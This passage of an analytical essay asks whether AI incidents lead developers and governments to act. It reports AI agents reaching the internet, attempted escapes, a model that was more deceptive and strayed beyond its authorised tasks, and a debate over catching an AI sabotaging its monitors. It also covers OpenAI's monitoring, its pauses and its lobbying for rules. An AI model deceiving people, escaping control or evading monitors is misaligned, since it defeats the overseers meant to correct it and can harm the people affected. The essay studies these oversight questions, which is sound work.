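Besides leading to laws, a warning might make developers more careful. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted that catching an AI trying to escape would make its developer stop using it. He thought some employees would be horrified, but others would reply that it had happened only once, or that the model was imitating science fiction. Because the model would be valuable and rivals would be close behind, the company might patch the behaviour and carry on. Shlegeris concluded that researchers should work on ways to limit the damage from models that people already know they can't trust.

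Others in that debate thought some discoveries would be hard to dismiss, such as catching an AI secretly sabotaging the systems that monitor it. Some also worried that good safeguards would weaken the warning. If a company catches every escape attempt early, outsiders may never see an escape, and the company can deal with the matter quietly.

OpenAI's conduct before July supports Shlegeris, since it continued its work after staff saw agents reach the internet in May. The company behaved differently after the break-in. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On 20 September, a network error gave a research model in training limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business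 Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

By September, OpenAI had suffered a public break-in, was facing a Senate inquiry, and had improved its monitoring. Either the break-in or the inquiry could explain why it stopped this time. Most likely, it had learned from the accident to take near misses seriously. If so, a developer that has never had an accident may learn less from the same alert.

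OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a developer can act on tests alone. The company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. No customer had been hurt. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

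GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the gap lasted only weeks. OpenAI may have acted as a careful company should, holding back a faulty model until it had a better one. But Shlegeris's argument would also lead us to expect this, with the company patching the problem and then carrying on as before. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the release alone. OpenAI also gave up less by holding back a model than it would have by withdrawing a product that people were already paying for.

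### Asking for rules and limiting liability

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to require itself and its competitors to take many of these precautions. The proposals include independent assessment, monitoring for misalignment, alignment tests that a model must pass before release, and prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company also supported four California bills, two of which the governor had just signed.

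OpenAI once opposed a California AI safety law that it later asked the state to toughen. Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Large developers can afford auditors and monitoring more easily than small ones can. A better reason to want common rules is the company's later argument, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), that a developer which holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Shlegeris had expected this pressure to keep developers going, and only a rule that binds them all would relieve it.

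Developers can also leave the cost of a failure with their customers. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. If an agent ruined the business of someone on a $20 monthly plan, that person could recover at most $240 under the clause, unless a court refused to apply it. Business customers can negotiate, and National Law Review advises them to check which side pays for an incident. Insurance may not cover the remaining losses, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that three insurers were seeking to exclude some AI-related losses.

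Such limits are common in software contracts and predate the break-ins. They still weaken the effect of any later warning, because a developer that pays little for a failure has less reason to prevent the next one. The limits can't bind outsiders like Hugging Face or Services Australia, which never agreed to the terms. The liability bill proposed in Congress would go further, because a contract with a customer can't cancel a developer's criminal liability.

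### Reports that moved a government before July

Unlike any reporting scheme, accidents have victims who complain, and they make news that people understand without knowing what alignment means. If most of the Engagious focus groups had missed even the Hugging Face break-in, a list of six training incidents would probably reach very few people. People had mostly shrugged off earlier laboratory findings, as Yudkowsky and Soares described.

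One set of reports did influence the US government. In early April 2026 Anthropic presented its Mythos model, emphasised the danger it posed to cybersecurity, and released it in stages. Independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks, which got officials' attention, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

By June, President Trump had signed an order creating nominally voluntary reviews of new models. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes this as part of a shift away from a hands-off policy. The White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to customers the government approved one by one. Even after OpenAI shared its plan with senior officials, the commerce secretary phoned Altman to warn against going ahead without approval from more agencies. The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 that month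 followed a demonstration by researchers rather than an attack. All of these measures came before the public had heard of any break-in, and they constrained developers more than most of what the government did afterwards.

Other circumstances made these warnings more effective. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which may have made officials quicker to act against it. The reports were also about people using AI to hack, a danger security agencies have worked on for decades. An agent that breaks in on its own is less familiar, and no agency had clear responsibility for it. Still, the spring's events show that a technical report can change policy without public alarm if it reaches officials who understand the danger and have the power to act.

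Pilots' reports go to people whose job is to study them. The United States has no equivalent yet for AI agents. NIST and the NSA invite companies to send them reports, but in November NIST still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.
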